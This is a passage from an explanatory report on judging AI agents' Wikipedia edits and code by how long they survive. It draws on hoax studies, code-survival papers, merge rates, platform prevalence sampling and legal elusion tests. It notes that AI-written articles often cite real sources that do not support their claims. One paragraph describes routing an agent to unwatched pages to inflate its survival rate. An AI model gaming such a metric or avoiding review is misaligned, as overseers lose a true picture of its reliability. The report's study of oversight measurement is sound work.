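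So the same bad edit can pass or fail a 48-hour survival test depending on whether the anti-vandalism bot is running that week. An outage affects a 90-day test less, since people have time to find what the bot missed. Outages also probably matter less for plausible errors. Anti-vandalism bots look for edits that resemble past vandalism, and a neat sentence with a wrong date doesn't, so a working bot would probably miss it too.

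### Errors with real citations

The evidence so far is about people who knew they were writing falsehoods. Errors in AI text, by contrast, are usually unintended, and they appear in well-formed paragraphs with footnotes. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, has examined such text more closely than almost anyone. Its programs supply about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors.

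Wiki Education ran 3,078 new articles from its programs, all created since 2022, through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, 2026). Pangram flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT came out. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, which was fewer than expected. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited a real and relevant source for a claim that the source did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

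Anyone can check that a source exists by clicking on a link or searching for a title, and a script could do much of the work. Checking that the source supports the sentence requires obtaining and reading it. By Wiki Education's numbers, at least 119 of the 178 articles failed verification and about 12 had fake sources, so a reviewer who only confirmed that the sources existed would have passed roughly nine in ten of the failing articles.

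A statement that fails verification may still be true, though Wiki Education points out that you can't tell from the cited source. But Wikipedia requires sources to support the claims attached to them, so an article full of such statements isn't fit for its purpose and is unsound by the definition used here.

The two-thirds figure comes from a staff review of only the articles that the detector had flagged, so there is no matching figure for human-written articles. Wiki Education's follow-up six months later, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports no good way of estimating how much AI text Pangram misses. The most important limit is that the flagged articles came from chatbots available up to mid-2025, often used by people new to Wikipedia. The follow-up still describes unsupported claims as frequent in the first half of 2026, but it gives no new rate, and the old one should not be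 used as an estimate for current models.

The kind of error is more instructive than the rate, because most of the text that Wiki Education reverted had looked acceptable on a cursory review. When staff proposed deleting some of the worst articles, other editors withdrew several of the proposals. Those editors had presumably at least glanced at the articles, but they kept text that failed a full check.

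An experiment by Kumar and colleagues helps explain this. They showed people 320 pairs of articles, one a hoax and one genuine, and asked which was the hoax. They had matched the hoaxes and genuine articles for length, links and formatting, and didn't let the raters search the web. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes were slightly longer on average. A classifier that could also use the creator's editing history and mentions in other articles got 86% right, but it did no better than chance when it could use only the page's appearance.

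Hoaxes that succeeded outside the experiment had the same advantages. Those that lasted had more of the links and formatting of a normal article than those that patrollers caught, which were almost entirely plain text. Pranksters had to put some effort into adding these features, but a language model produces them by default, so the signs that used to give away a careless contributor are no longer much help in judging whether the content is right.

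### Rules against AI text, and a tool for producing more of it

Wikipedia's editors responded to AI text by making it easier to remove. By early 2026, English Wikipedia had a guideline against using language models to generate new articles and a rule that lets administrators delete unreviewed AI-generated pages without the usual discussion. A March 2026 guideline extended the restriction to existing articles but still permits AI-assisted translation, as Wiki Education notes.

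These rules give editors a reason to look for signs that an AI wrote something, but not to check whether it is accurate. They therefore raise *f*, the chance of removing a sound edit, as well as *d*. Suppose that before the rules editors removed one unsound edit in six and no sound ones, so an edit's survival multiplied the odds that it was sound by 1.2. If they now remove half of the unsound edits and 40% of the sound ones, the multiplier is 0.6/0.5, still 1.2. Editors would be removing far more AI text, but an edit's survival would be no stronger evidence of its quality than before.

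Wiki Education's procedure is better because it also includes a check of the content. Staff remove flagged text from the live article and ask the person who added it to confirm every claim by quoting the supporting passage from the source. If the person can, the text may go back. The program also seems to have discouraged people from adding such text. In the second half of 2025, 5% of participants triggered an alert for a live article, while Wiki Education had expected about 25% from the earlier trend. But the procedure depends on paid staff, which most of Wikipedia doesn't have.

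Editors on Korean Wikipedia instead adopted an AI tool, WikiVault, which mainly translates articles from English. One of them built it with support from the association Wikimedia Korea. Song and colleagues found that only 55 people, most of them experienced editors, used it in its first ten months. These users created 7,607 articles, 11.1% of all new articles, and added 27% of all new text, measured in bytes.

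The tool came with a notice that users must review its output, but editors interpreted this differently. One told Song and colleagues about comparing the English original with two machine translations before publishing. Another usually published straight away and planned to look at the text later. Even careful reviewers often trusted the English article's sources because they couldn't access them from Korea, so a faithful translation can repeat errors in the original.

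Reviewing soon fell behind. One editor counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Editors set up a team to work through them, and on February 23, 2026 the community introduced a daily limit on how much each person could use WikiVault. The limit reduced incoming work, whereas the English rules mostly made it easier to discard work already submitted.

Edits to the articles after their creation fit the pattern of early attention. Song and colleagues matched 4,360 articles created with WikiVault to similar ones created without it. In the week of their creation, the WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed. The gap fell to two points a week later and then nearly vanished, and the new articles attracted no lasting extra attention from editors despite the backlog. Some of the early removals may have been authors tidying up their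 own drafts rather than independent review.

Korean Wikipedia has one great advantage for anyone judging a forecast, because WikiVault tags its edits and the community lists the translations that still need review. If the list is up to date, a resolver can see which surviving articles nobody has checked. On English Wikipedia, editors remove AI text when they recognise it, so most of the AI text that remains either falls under one of the exceptions or hasn't been identified, and there is no public list of the unidentified text.

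### Which detection probability to use

The choice of evidence can change the answer to the forecast that at least 90% of the thousand edits would be sound. If editors were right about all 50 of the edits they removed, the estimates imply:

| Source of *d* | *d* | Unsound edits implied | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught hoaxes, after one month | 96% | 52 | 95% |
| Planted fibs, top of the margin of error | 54% | 93 | 91% |
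| Planted fibs, best estimate | 36% | 140 | 86% |
| Planted fibs, bottom of the margin of error | 21% | 238 | 76% |

The hoax figure is the wrong one to use, even though the forecast easily comes true under it. It leaves out every hoax that nobody caught, and it describes new articles that a patroller had examined. The speeds at which editors catch mass deletions and obscenities are even less suitable, but they are useful as a ceiling on how well editors catch plausible errors. If editors miss some share of obvious damage, they will almost certainly miss a larger share of plausible errors.

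Magnus's fibs are a closer match because they were single false statements in otherwise sound articles. Even so, 36% may be too high for AI text, because it includes fibs that editors only flagged, which would still count as survivors. The fibs also lacked citations, which gave patrollers an easy reason to object. One patroller sent an automated warning about adding content without a reliable source, and the flag on the Hume page was a request for a citation. An AI-written sentence usually comes with a footnote, so an editor has to read the source to find the error.

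Other considerations point towards a higher number. The fibs had only 48 hours to attract attention, while the agent's edits had 90 days. The association effect also applies to an agent that makes a thousand edits from one account, because a single bad edit can lead someone to look through all the others, as happened to Halavais. That person may check each edit properly or remove them all, good and bad, and the resolver would need to know which. Detection may also improve now that editors can have a language model compare an article with its sources. The test on featured articles suggests that this could uncover errors that survived years of human review.

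The sizes of these adjustments are uncertain, so a detection probability borrowed from Wikipedia research is most useful for judging whether a question is close. If only five of an agent's thousand edits had been removed, even a *d* of 10% would imply that 95% were sound, and the resolver could answer yes with some confidence. With 50 removals, the answer depends on where *d* falls within the margin of error of a single small experiment, so the resolver will have to check some of the edits.

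## Measuring survival against the scrutiny received

Checking edits is slow, so the resolver of the thousand-edit question should first learn what they can from the record of removals. They know that 95% of the edits lasted 90 days, on busy and quiet pages alike, but not yet how many people had a chance to object to each one. Researchers have tried to account for this by counting how many readers or later editors a contribution has had, as well as how many days it has lasted.

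### How survival analysis works

*Survival analysis* is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until some event. Medical researchers use it to study the time until death or relapse, and software researchers use it to study how long a line of code lasts before someone changes it. For an encyclopedia edit, the event is someone removing or changing it. An edit that is still up when observation ends is *censored*.

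Suppose an agent makes ten edits, and someone removes one on its tenth day. Four others have been up for only 30 days when the resolver collects the data. Of the remaining five, someone removes one on its 60th day. The standard method, the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, takes the share of edits that survived each removal, counting only edits observed for that long, and multiplies these shares together. Nine-tenths survived day 10 and four-fifths survived day 60, which makes 72%. The *survival curve* is this running product plotted against time. Dividing the eight edits still standing by the original ten would give 80%, because it treats the four recent edits as if they had survived to day 60.

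The method works only if edits drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to their quality. If the agent's operator switched to a better model a month ago, the four recent edits are probably better than the older ones, and 72% is too low.

The *hazard* is the rate of removal among edits still standing at a given moment. A *hazard ratio*, such as the 0.83 for agents' code mentioned earlier, is one group's hazard divided by another's. Researchers usually estimate the ratio with a *Cox model*, which can adjust for other differences between the groups. The usual form of the model assumes that the ratio stays the same over time, which is often untrue.

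On a wiki, the hazard of an edit being removed is roughly how often people examine it multiplied by the chance that they remove it when they do. A low hazard ratio can therefore result from less frequent examination or from a lower chance of removal after examination.

### Days, views, edits and reviews

Two edits that have both lasted 90 days may have had very different amounts of scrutiny. Here is an invented example:

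| Since the edit | Busy page | Quiet page |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 90 | 90 |
| Page views | 1,000 | 5 |
| Later edits by other people | 6 | 0 |
| Reviews by someone able to judge it | 1 | 0 |

Each row is a possible way to measure survival. Days are the easiest to count, but they add up just as fast when nobody opens the page.

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, counted views instead. An editor earns one *persistent word view* each time someone views a page that still contains a word the editor added. If a word lasts through four versions of a page, and each version gets 100 views, the editor earns 400 persistent word views. The researchers reasoned that text is likely to be valuable if many people view it without changing or deleting it. Wikipedia had not kept its old logs, so they estimated the views from a month of 2007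 server records, scaling each page's traffic to earlier years.

Priedhorsky and colleagues measured damage by page rather than by word, because one wrong word can mislead a reader. They looked for edits that exactly restored an earlier version and had comments suggesting that the editor was repairing damage. They found about 2.1 million incidents between September 2002 and October 2006. Of an estimated 51 billion page views, 188 million (0.37%) were of a damaged page, and the share in the final month was 0.67%.

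Editors repaired most of this damage before many people had seen it. The figure for ten views comes from *A Jury of Your Peers* (Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, 2009), a later paper that cites the same research.

| Views of the damaged page | Incidents not yet repaired |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |

These figures have the same gap as the hoax records, because they include only damage that somebody repaired. They also cover mostly crude damage. In a sample that three judges examined by hand, only about 20% of the incidents involved misinformation. At least one judge saw misinformation in 126 incidents, but all three agreed on only 28. A reader who glances at the page will probably be worse at recognizing misinformation than these judges, who were looking for damage and could spend a minute or two on research.

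Halfaker and colleagues preferred to count later edits. They pointed out that poor text can last for months in an article that people seldom revise, and argued that each revision is a critical review by an active editor. Their measure, *word persistence*, uses the number of revisions that each added word survives:

word persistence = average of log(revisions survived), over all the words added

The logarithm means that going from one revision to ten counts as much as going from ten to 100. Measuring survival in revisions suits forecasts about AI better than measuring it in days, because unchecked work on a page that nobody edits gets no extra credit for lasting another year.

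Halfaker and colleagues tested whether the measure tracks quality by comparing it with the grades that Wikipedia's volunteers give to articles. When the average persistence of an article's editors was one standard deviation higher, the article rose by an extra tenth of a grade over six months. That is a small effect, but nine in ten articles in the sample didn't rise at all in that time. The researchers assume that editors are equally likely to review every word on the page, but acknowledge that people may read the top of an article more carefully than the end.

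Some editors are better judges than others. Adler and de Alfaro (2006), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, allowed for this by computing a reputation for every author from what happened to that author's work. When someone edits a page and leaves an earlier author's text in place, the earlier author's reputation rises by an amount proportional to

(share of the text still present) × (length of the text)^*a* × log(1 + *R*)

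where *R* is the later editor's own reputation and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the reward for sheer length. Only the next ten versions count, so that authors on busy pages don't gain reputation forever.

Authors can also lose reputation. Let *d* be the number of word changes that separate two versions of a page. Adler and de Alfaro score an edit by whether it brought the page closer to a later version:

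[*d*(before, later) − *d*(after, later)] / *d*(before, after)

The score is +1 if the later editor kept the whole edit and −1 if they undid it. An edit that later editors refine usually scores in between, so its author loses little or nothing.

On French Wikipedia, authors with low reputations wrote 8.4% of the new text but 38% of the text that others removed almost immediately. Still, others removed only 5.8% of these authors' text that quickly. New accounts start near the bottom of the scale because vandals could otherwise escape a bad reputation by registering again, so the low-reputation group included many good newcomers. An AI agent with a new account would start there too. If it worked only on pages that nobody else edited, its reputation would stay low, accurately reflecting how little anyone had learned about its work.

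When judging whether work is sound, it is best to measure its survival by the number of reviews it has had from competent people. Wikipedia keeps few records of such reviews, but code projects keep many. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests had some recorded review, but for 58% of those, the only reviewers were other AI agents. A person had left a review on only about 30% of all the pull requests. People may have read more than that, since a maintainer can read code without commenting on it.

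A recorded human review may not be independent either. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the only person who examines an agent's pull request is most often the one who set the agent to work. Human code doesn't always get an independent check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, across five repositories, someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of human ones. In one of them, airbyte, 152 of 162 human pull requests were merged, mostly by their own authors, although others had approved only 17.

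### The thousand edits, counted by view

Suppose each of the agent's edits to a busy page gets 1,000 views in its 90 days, and each edit to a quiet page gets five.

| | Edits | Total views | Removed or changed | Survival | Removals per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy pages | 200 | 200,000 | 10 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Quiet pages | 800 | 4,000 | 40 | 95% | 10 |

The survival rates are equal, but the removal rate per view is 200 times higher on the quiet pages. This does not mean that the agent's work there is 200 times worse. Patrollers may remove a new edit before any ordinary reader has viewed the page. Obvious errors also disappear within the first few views, and a busy page then collects hundreds more views with few errors left to catch.

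Suppose 5% of the edits in each group are obvious nonsense that the first viewer removes, and the rest are sound. The agent is then equally good in both places, but the removal rate per view is about 200 times higher on the quiet pages because the busy pages get far more views.

It is fairer to compare edits after the same number of views. The quiet-page edits had five views each, so the resolver should count how many busy-page edits had been removed by their fifth view. In the Wikipedia damage data, between 42% and 70% of repairs had happened by then. If six of the ten busy-page removals came that early, the removal rate at five views is 3% on busy pages and 5% on quiet ones, a difference that could easily be chance with so few removals. If only one of the ten came that early, the rates are 0.5% and 5%, which would be good evidence that the agent does worse on quiet pages, provided patrollers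 treat both kinds of page alike.

Comparing edits at equal exposure is fair but misses errors that take more views to find. The quiet-page edits are censored at five views. In the version with six early removals, later views on busy pages led to four more removals among 194 edits. The same rate would remove about 16 of the 760 edits still standing on quiet pages, but only if hidden errors are equally common there, and the resolver has no evidence of that.

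### What happened to 648,959 lines of code

*Will It Survive?*, which compared agents' and people's code in 215 repositories, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, giving every line at least five months of follow-up. It excluded code that people had copied from elsewhere or that tools regenerate in bulk. It counted a line as surviving until someone changed or deleted it for any reason. In an audited sample of pull requests attributed to agents, the agent had made substantive changes in 87%.

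The result depends on what counts as one contribution. In a hypothetical example from the study, people add 100 pull requests to a repository. One has 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 have ten lines each, which nobody ever changes. The share of human code that changed is 91% when counted by line but 1% when counted by pull request.

The hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) gives each pull request equal weight. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of the human ones. With equal weight for each line, the ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), so there was no clear difference. Large pull requests dominate the line-weighted result, and one of them supplied 41.6% of all the lines from the agent Devin.

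The ratio also fell over time, from 1.01 in the first two weeks to 0.85 from then until day 90 and 0.65 afterwards. Over the first 90 days, an agent's line lasted on average only 0.8 days longer than a human's, which could be due to chance. A forecast with a 90-day window would have missed most of the difference in survival.

To test whether the agents did well only because they worked in files that people seldom change, the researchers adjusted for each file's age and recent changes, whether the pull request had created it, and whether it contained tests. The hazard ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.88, so these factors explained about a quarter of the agents' advantage. Tests probably contributed, since they made up 35.6% of the lines from agents that a developer supervises, compared with 24.1% of human lines, and lines in test files changed less often than others. As noted earlier, maintainers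 are also especially likely to merge tests without review.

The researchers then divided the repositories into three groups by number of pull requests. The hazard ratios were 0.83, 0.63 and 0.86, so the agents' advantage was not limited to projects with few pull requests or to those with many. The evidence is thin for one group, whose interval ran from 0.44 to 1.57.

The last check was on why people changed the code. If agents' code survives only because its faults take longer to appear, bug fixes should make up a larger share of changes to agents' code than of changes to human code. The shares were 35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for human code, and the study found no sign of late-appearing defects in this small gap.

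This check can't rule out hidden faults, because people don't fix faults they haven't found. If people examined the agents' code half as closely, they might find half as many faults and also make half as many other changes, so bug fixes would still make up the same share of changes. *Will It Survive?* warns that code may stay unmodified "because its defects have not been found yet", and that stable code may be in parts of a system that rarely change.

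The bug-fix shares are also rough, because the study identified bug fixes by keywords in developers' messages about their changes. The same researchers, Rahman and colleagues, later compared this method with 618 labels assigned by hand. The keyword method's agreement with those labels was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while language models scored about 0.7. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers found that about one in four changes fixed a defect, for both agents' code and human code.

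### Evidence that agents' code needs more fixing

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories for up to 13 months and came to a less favourable conclusion. After adjustment, they found no clear difference in survival between agents' lines and human lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 and an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. In the raw data, 75.8% of the agents' lines survived compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agents' lines were younger on average and came from a different mix of projects and files.

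Xia and Miller also treated the reasons for changing a line as *competing risks*. If someone deletes a line while redesigning a feature, nobody can later fix a bug in it, so a simple count of bug fixes is hard to interpret without knowing what else happened to the code. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans' lines. The hazard of corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for agents' code. Two bodies of code can therefore survive equally often even though people find more faults in one.

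It is unclear how general this result is. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was clearly different from 1.

Automated scanners avoid unequal attention because they check every line by the same rules, whether or not anyone reads it. But their results conflict as well. Xia and Miller found 14% more security warnings per line in agents' code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents' code was less likely than human code to contain signs of a security weakness (odds ratio 0.63). The two studies used different samples and measures, and scanners find only the kinds of fault their rules describe.

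Review before the merge also seems to matter. In Xia and Miller's data, each ten-point rise in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review was associated with a roughly 6% higher hazard for agents' code relative to human code. This is only a correlation, but it would make sense if reviewers catch faults that people would otherwise find later. If so, poor survival can be a sign of weak scrutiny before the merge as well as strong scrutiny after it.

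### Merge rates

Survival studies cover only merged code, so they leave out everything that maintainers turned down. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) splits the merge rate mentioned earlier, which covers 33,596 pull requests, by agent. The table sets these figures beside the hazard ratios from *Will It Survive?*, with each pull request weighted equally.

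| Agent | Pull requests merged | Hazard ratio after merging (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 0.69 (0.57–0.84) |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 1.81 (0.91–3.60) |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.66 (0.81–3.41) |
| Devin | 53.8% | 0.96 (0.82–1.11) |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 0.75 (0.59–0.94) |

The survival figures for Cursor and Claude Code rest on only 44 and 31 pull requests, but the other rows show that agents with very different merge rates can produce merged code that survives about equally well. Maintainers merged Codex's work nearly twice as often as Copilot's, and the merged code from both lasted longer than human code by a similar margin. One likely reason for the difference in merge rates is that a developer looks at Codex's work before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens its own, so Codex's failures are more likely to be discarded before anyone counts them.

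Merge rates also vary by type of task. Maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, but 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make software faster. The choice of projects may affect merge rates just as much. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests in its sample, compared with 59.0% in the table.

A merge or a rejection doesn't prove that anyone judged the code. Ehsani and colleagues examined a sample of 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% had closed without meaningful human attention. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged ones and found no feedback to the agent and no changes by a reviewer in 79% of them. Some of that code may have been good enough to need no comment.

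A forecast about reliability has to combine both stages. Multiplying the merge rate by the share of merged lines still unmodified at the end of 2025 gives about 62% for Codex and 33% for Copilot. Survival alone would have put the two agents within two percentage points of each other. The combined figures are crude because the two studies sampled different projects, and they describe agents from 2025.

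### How the clocks go wrong

Page views are a poor measure of checking because most readers don't edit. In early 2006, somebody deleted the entire text of Wikipedia's article "Message". It stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views, though readers must have noticed. People edited that article only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view a page and how often they edit it. So 1,000 views of an article are weak evidence that a date in it is right.

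Later edits aren't necessarily checks either. In October 2005, a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with false claims. An editor removed the claims the next day but did not restore the introduction, which stayed missing through five more revisions until February 2006. Someone who fixes a comma in the last paragraph hasn't endorsed a date in the first, so Adler and de Alfaro go too far when they argue that if a contribution has survived for a long time, "its quality is essentially proven" because every later editor has implicitly voted for it.

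The opposite error is to treat every removal as a failure. Adler and de Alfaro asked volunteers to rate text that had been removed from Italian Wikipedia soon after it was added. The volunteers judged 74% of the text by low-reputation authors bad, but 85% of the text by higher-reputation authors good. Editors often replace sound work with something better or reorganise the page around it. They also defend their own words. Halfaker and colleagues found that the chance of a revert rose with the number of active editors whose words an edit had removed, whatever the quality of the author's recent work. The chance reached about one-half for the edits that affected the most editors.

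An agent can therefore get a high survival rate by adding text to pages with no active editors and never removing anyone's words. This needn't be deliberate, since short, neglected articles are a natural place to add material. But if a forecast's resolution depends on the survival rate, an operator who wants the forecast to come true has a reason to send the agent to those pages.

Agents also revise each other's work, which makes later edits harder to interpret. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the changes to lines that agents had written, perhaps because agents and people tend to work in different parts of a project. But in Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that modified agents' code. When a second copy of the same model edits a page and leaves a passage unchanged, that is weaker evidence that the passage is correct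 than when an independent editor does so, because both copies may miss the same errors.

### What a survival figure must report

A report of a survival rate should explain what the rate measures and how the analyst chose the contributions, because that choice can change the result substantially. When Rahman and colleagues kept only code with at least eight months of follow-up, they lost 61.7% of Devin's lines, and Devin's hazard ratio in a comparison across repositories rose from 0.90 to 1.70. The ratio rose because the requirement excluded a few large pull requests whose lines rarely changed, not because the follow-up was longer.

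The margin of error also has to allow for contributions that are kept or removed together. Treating 644,177 lines of code as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow, because one commit can change thousands of lines in the same repository. The association effect causes the same problem on Wikipedia.

For the agent's edits to quiet pages, a usable report might look like this. The numbers on scrutiny are again invented.

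| What to report | Quiet pages |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 800 edits, with none left out |
| Event and period | Someone removes the edit or changes its meaning within 90 days |
| Survival | 760 edits, or 95% |
| Exposure | Five views each; nobody else has edited 640 of the pages since |
| Known checks by someone able to judge | 60 edits, of which 40 were removed as wrong and 20 kept |
| Unchecked survivors | 740 edits |
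| Comparison group | Human edits of the same kind to the same pages, at equal exposure |

The last three rows make the 95% much less impressive. Two-thirds of the edits known to have been checked were wrong. But people mostly check edits that already look suspicious, so the resolver can't assume that two-thirds of the other 740 are wrong.

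## What spam research teaches about the items filters miss

The 740 edits that nobody is known to have checked are like messages that a spam filter has delivered. The filter's log lists the messages it blocked, but it records any spam the filter missed as ordinary mail. To learn how much spam got through, someone has to open a sample of the delivered messages. Large platforms check samples of posts and videos in the same way, and lawyers check samples of the documents that a search has excluded.

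### How platforms measure what they missed

Facebook publishes a "proactive rate" for hate speech, the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. Facebook (2021) put it at over 97%, but acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Suppose a platform has 10,000 hateful posts and removes 1,000, of which its software found 970 and users reported 30. The proactive rate is 97% even though 9,000 hateful posts are still up, and it would also be 97% if those 1,000 had been the only ones.

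The company therefore relies more on *prevalence*, the share of all items or views that is bad, including any that nobody detected. Facebook measures it by views, sampling the content that people saw and labeling how much of it broke the rules. Facebook (2019) compares this to testing air quality, where regulators measure the percentage of nitrogen dioxide in the air. For bullying and harassment, Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) gives a prevalence of 0.08% of views on Facebook and 0.04–0.05% on Instagram.

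YouTube's version is the *violative view rate*, the percentage of video views that go to videos that break its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube calculates it by sampling views, having reviewers check the videos, and combining their decisions. The rate excludes spam, so it can't be used to estimate how much spam is on the site. The NZ Herald reported that the rate was between 0.63% and 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017. YouTube would not disclose the total number of violating views, which can be very large even when the percentage is small.

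Reviewers make mistakes too. When Meta measures how often its removals are correct, it may have two people label the same item and a third settle any disagreement. Language models are starting to do some of this labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples views every day, has a model label them, and checks the model against a "gold set" of trusted labels. Because violations are rare, the system picks more of the content that looks risky or gets many views. The estimate can still be unbiased if an item that was ten times as likely to be picked counts for a tenth as much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company's next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence.

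The platforms grade themselves, but they have let some outsiders review their methods. Google commissioned and paid for *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment of the statistics. Barnett read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists and analysed summary data, and found the method "thoroughly sensible", according to Analysis Group's summary. Facebook also gave an advisory group confidential details of how it samples and labels content, according to its *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). These reviews are decent evidence that the methods are sound, but the public still can't check the labels.

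### Counting views or counting items

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that the company counts views because a piece of hate speech seen by a million people in ten minutes is far worse than one seen by ten people in half an hour. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* makes the same point with the example of a video that stays up for over a day but gets only 100 views. Both companies want to know how much harm reaches their users, and weighting by views is right for that purpose. Persistent word views, the Wikipedia measure described earlier, also weight text by views.

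However, a forecast that an agent's edits will be sound is about edits, so each edit counts once, even if only five people see it. The thousand-edit example shows how much it matters whether we count edits or views. Under the detection probabilities assumed earlier, editors removed ten of the 12 unsound edits on busy pages and 40 of the 240 on quiet pages. Suppose that over the next 90 days each remaining unsound edit again gets 1,000 views on a busy page or five on a quiet one.

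| | Edits still standing | Of which unsound | Views | Views of unsound edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy pages | 190 | 2 | 190,000 | 2,000 |
| Quiet pages | 760 | 200 | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| All pages | 950 | 202 | 193,800 | 3,000 |
| Prevalence | | 21% of edits | | 1.5% of views |

More than a fifth of the surviving edits are unsound, but the unsound ones get only 1.5% of the views. Even if all 760 edits on quiet pages were unsound, the view-weighted figure would rise only to 3%. A random sample of 1,000 views would include about 20 from quiet pages, so reviewers would see little of the pages where the agent does most of its editing.

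Weighting by item can mislead in the other direction. If ten more of the busy-page edits were unsound, the share of unsound edits would rise by only one percentage point, to 22%, but their share of views would more than quadruple, to 6.7%. Forecasters should use the view-weighted figure to predict how often readers will run into an AI's mistakes, and the item-weighted figure to predict how reliably the AI works.

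### The dispute over Twitter's 5%

In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In July he tried to withdraw, partly because he said Twitter had miscounted its spam accounts. Twitter had estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" in the last quarter of 2021. That term roughly means accounts that log in on a given day and could see advertising.

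Twitter defended the estimate in a court filing, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022) reproduces. Each day, the company randomly sampled 100 of these accounts, or about 9,000 a quarter. Several people reviewed each account, using both private data and what anyone could see on the site.

Musk objected that 100 accounts were less than 0.00005% of daily users. This was a weak objection, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 9,000 accounts, sampling error on an estimate of 5% is about half a percentage point either way.

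Twitter's automated systems typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day, and human reviewers estimated how much spam remained among the users Twitter counted. Musk also complained that people did this reviewing instead of AI. Techdirt's *Elon Musk Still Wants Everyone (Including The Judge) To Believe His Fight* defended keeping the two jobs separate. Software that has let an account through once will probably do so again, so it would be a poor way to measure what it had missed.

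The complaints about definitions are harder to dismiss. Musk alleged that the reviewers applied "unidentified standards" and that Twitter's executives couldn't explain how the company picked the accounts. Twitter replied that it had explained both. It had also warned in its annual report that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the true number could be higher. Researchers writing for Nieman Lab (2022) pointed out that people hack, rent and lend accounts, and that software and a person sometimes run an account together, so any line between real and fake will produce mistakes. If 3% of accounts are clearly spam and another 4% are borderline, the answer can be anywhere from 3% to 7%, depending on how reviewers treat the borderline ones, and a bigger sample doesn't narrow that range.

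Outsiders' estimates were no better founded. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that in May, Musk put spam at 20% or more of accounts and proposed to check 100 random followers of Twitter's account. But an account's followers aren't a random sample of daily users. Musk's lawyers later used a public bot-detection tool to argue for a figure of at least 10%. Twitter answered that they had applied the tool to the wrong set of accounts, and that it had rated Musk's own account a likely bot.

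Nobody outside Twitter could repeat its test, because they didn't know which accounts it counted on a given day and couldn't see the private data. In August 2022, the judge in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al* (McCormick, 2022) rejected most of Musk's data requests as "absurdly broad" but ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts from its audit of that quarter, along with documents showing how it had selected them. Only an agreed list of Musk's lawyers and data scientists would see the accounts. Musk completed the purchase in October, before any trial, so no court ruled on whether the estimate was right.

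### Testing the discard pile

Lawyers have a similar problem when a company must hand over every document relevant to a lawsuit but has too many to read. They use search terms or software to pick out the documents likely to be relevant, and call the rest the *null set*. The other side wants to know what is in it.

An *elusion test* estimates this from a random sample of the null set. According to the law firm Sidley, the null set includes both documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers read and judged irrelevant. The *elusion rate* is the share of the sample that is relevant. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic documents, recommends the test especially when relevant documents are rare, because a sample of the whole collection would then contain too few of them to be very useful.

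Suppose a search turns up 8,100 relevant documents and leaves 90,000 in the null set. Lawyers read a random 1,500 of those and find 15 that are relevant, an elusion rate of 1%. Then

documents missed = 1% × 90,000 = 900

share of relevant documents found = 8,100 / (8,100 + 900) = 90%

The share of relevant documents that a search finds is called *recall*. A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. If the search had turned up only 100 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion rate would mean it had found 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

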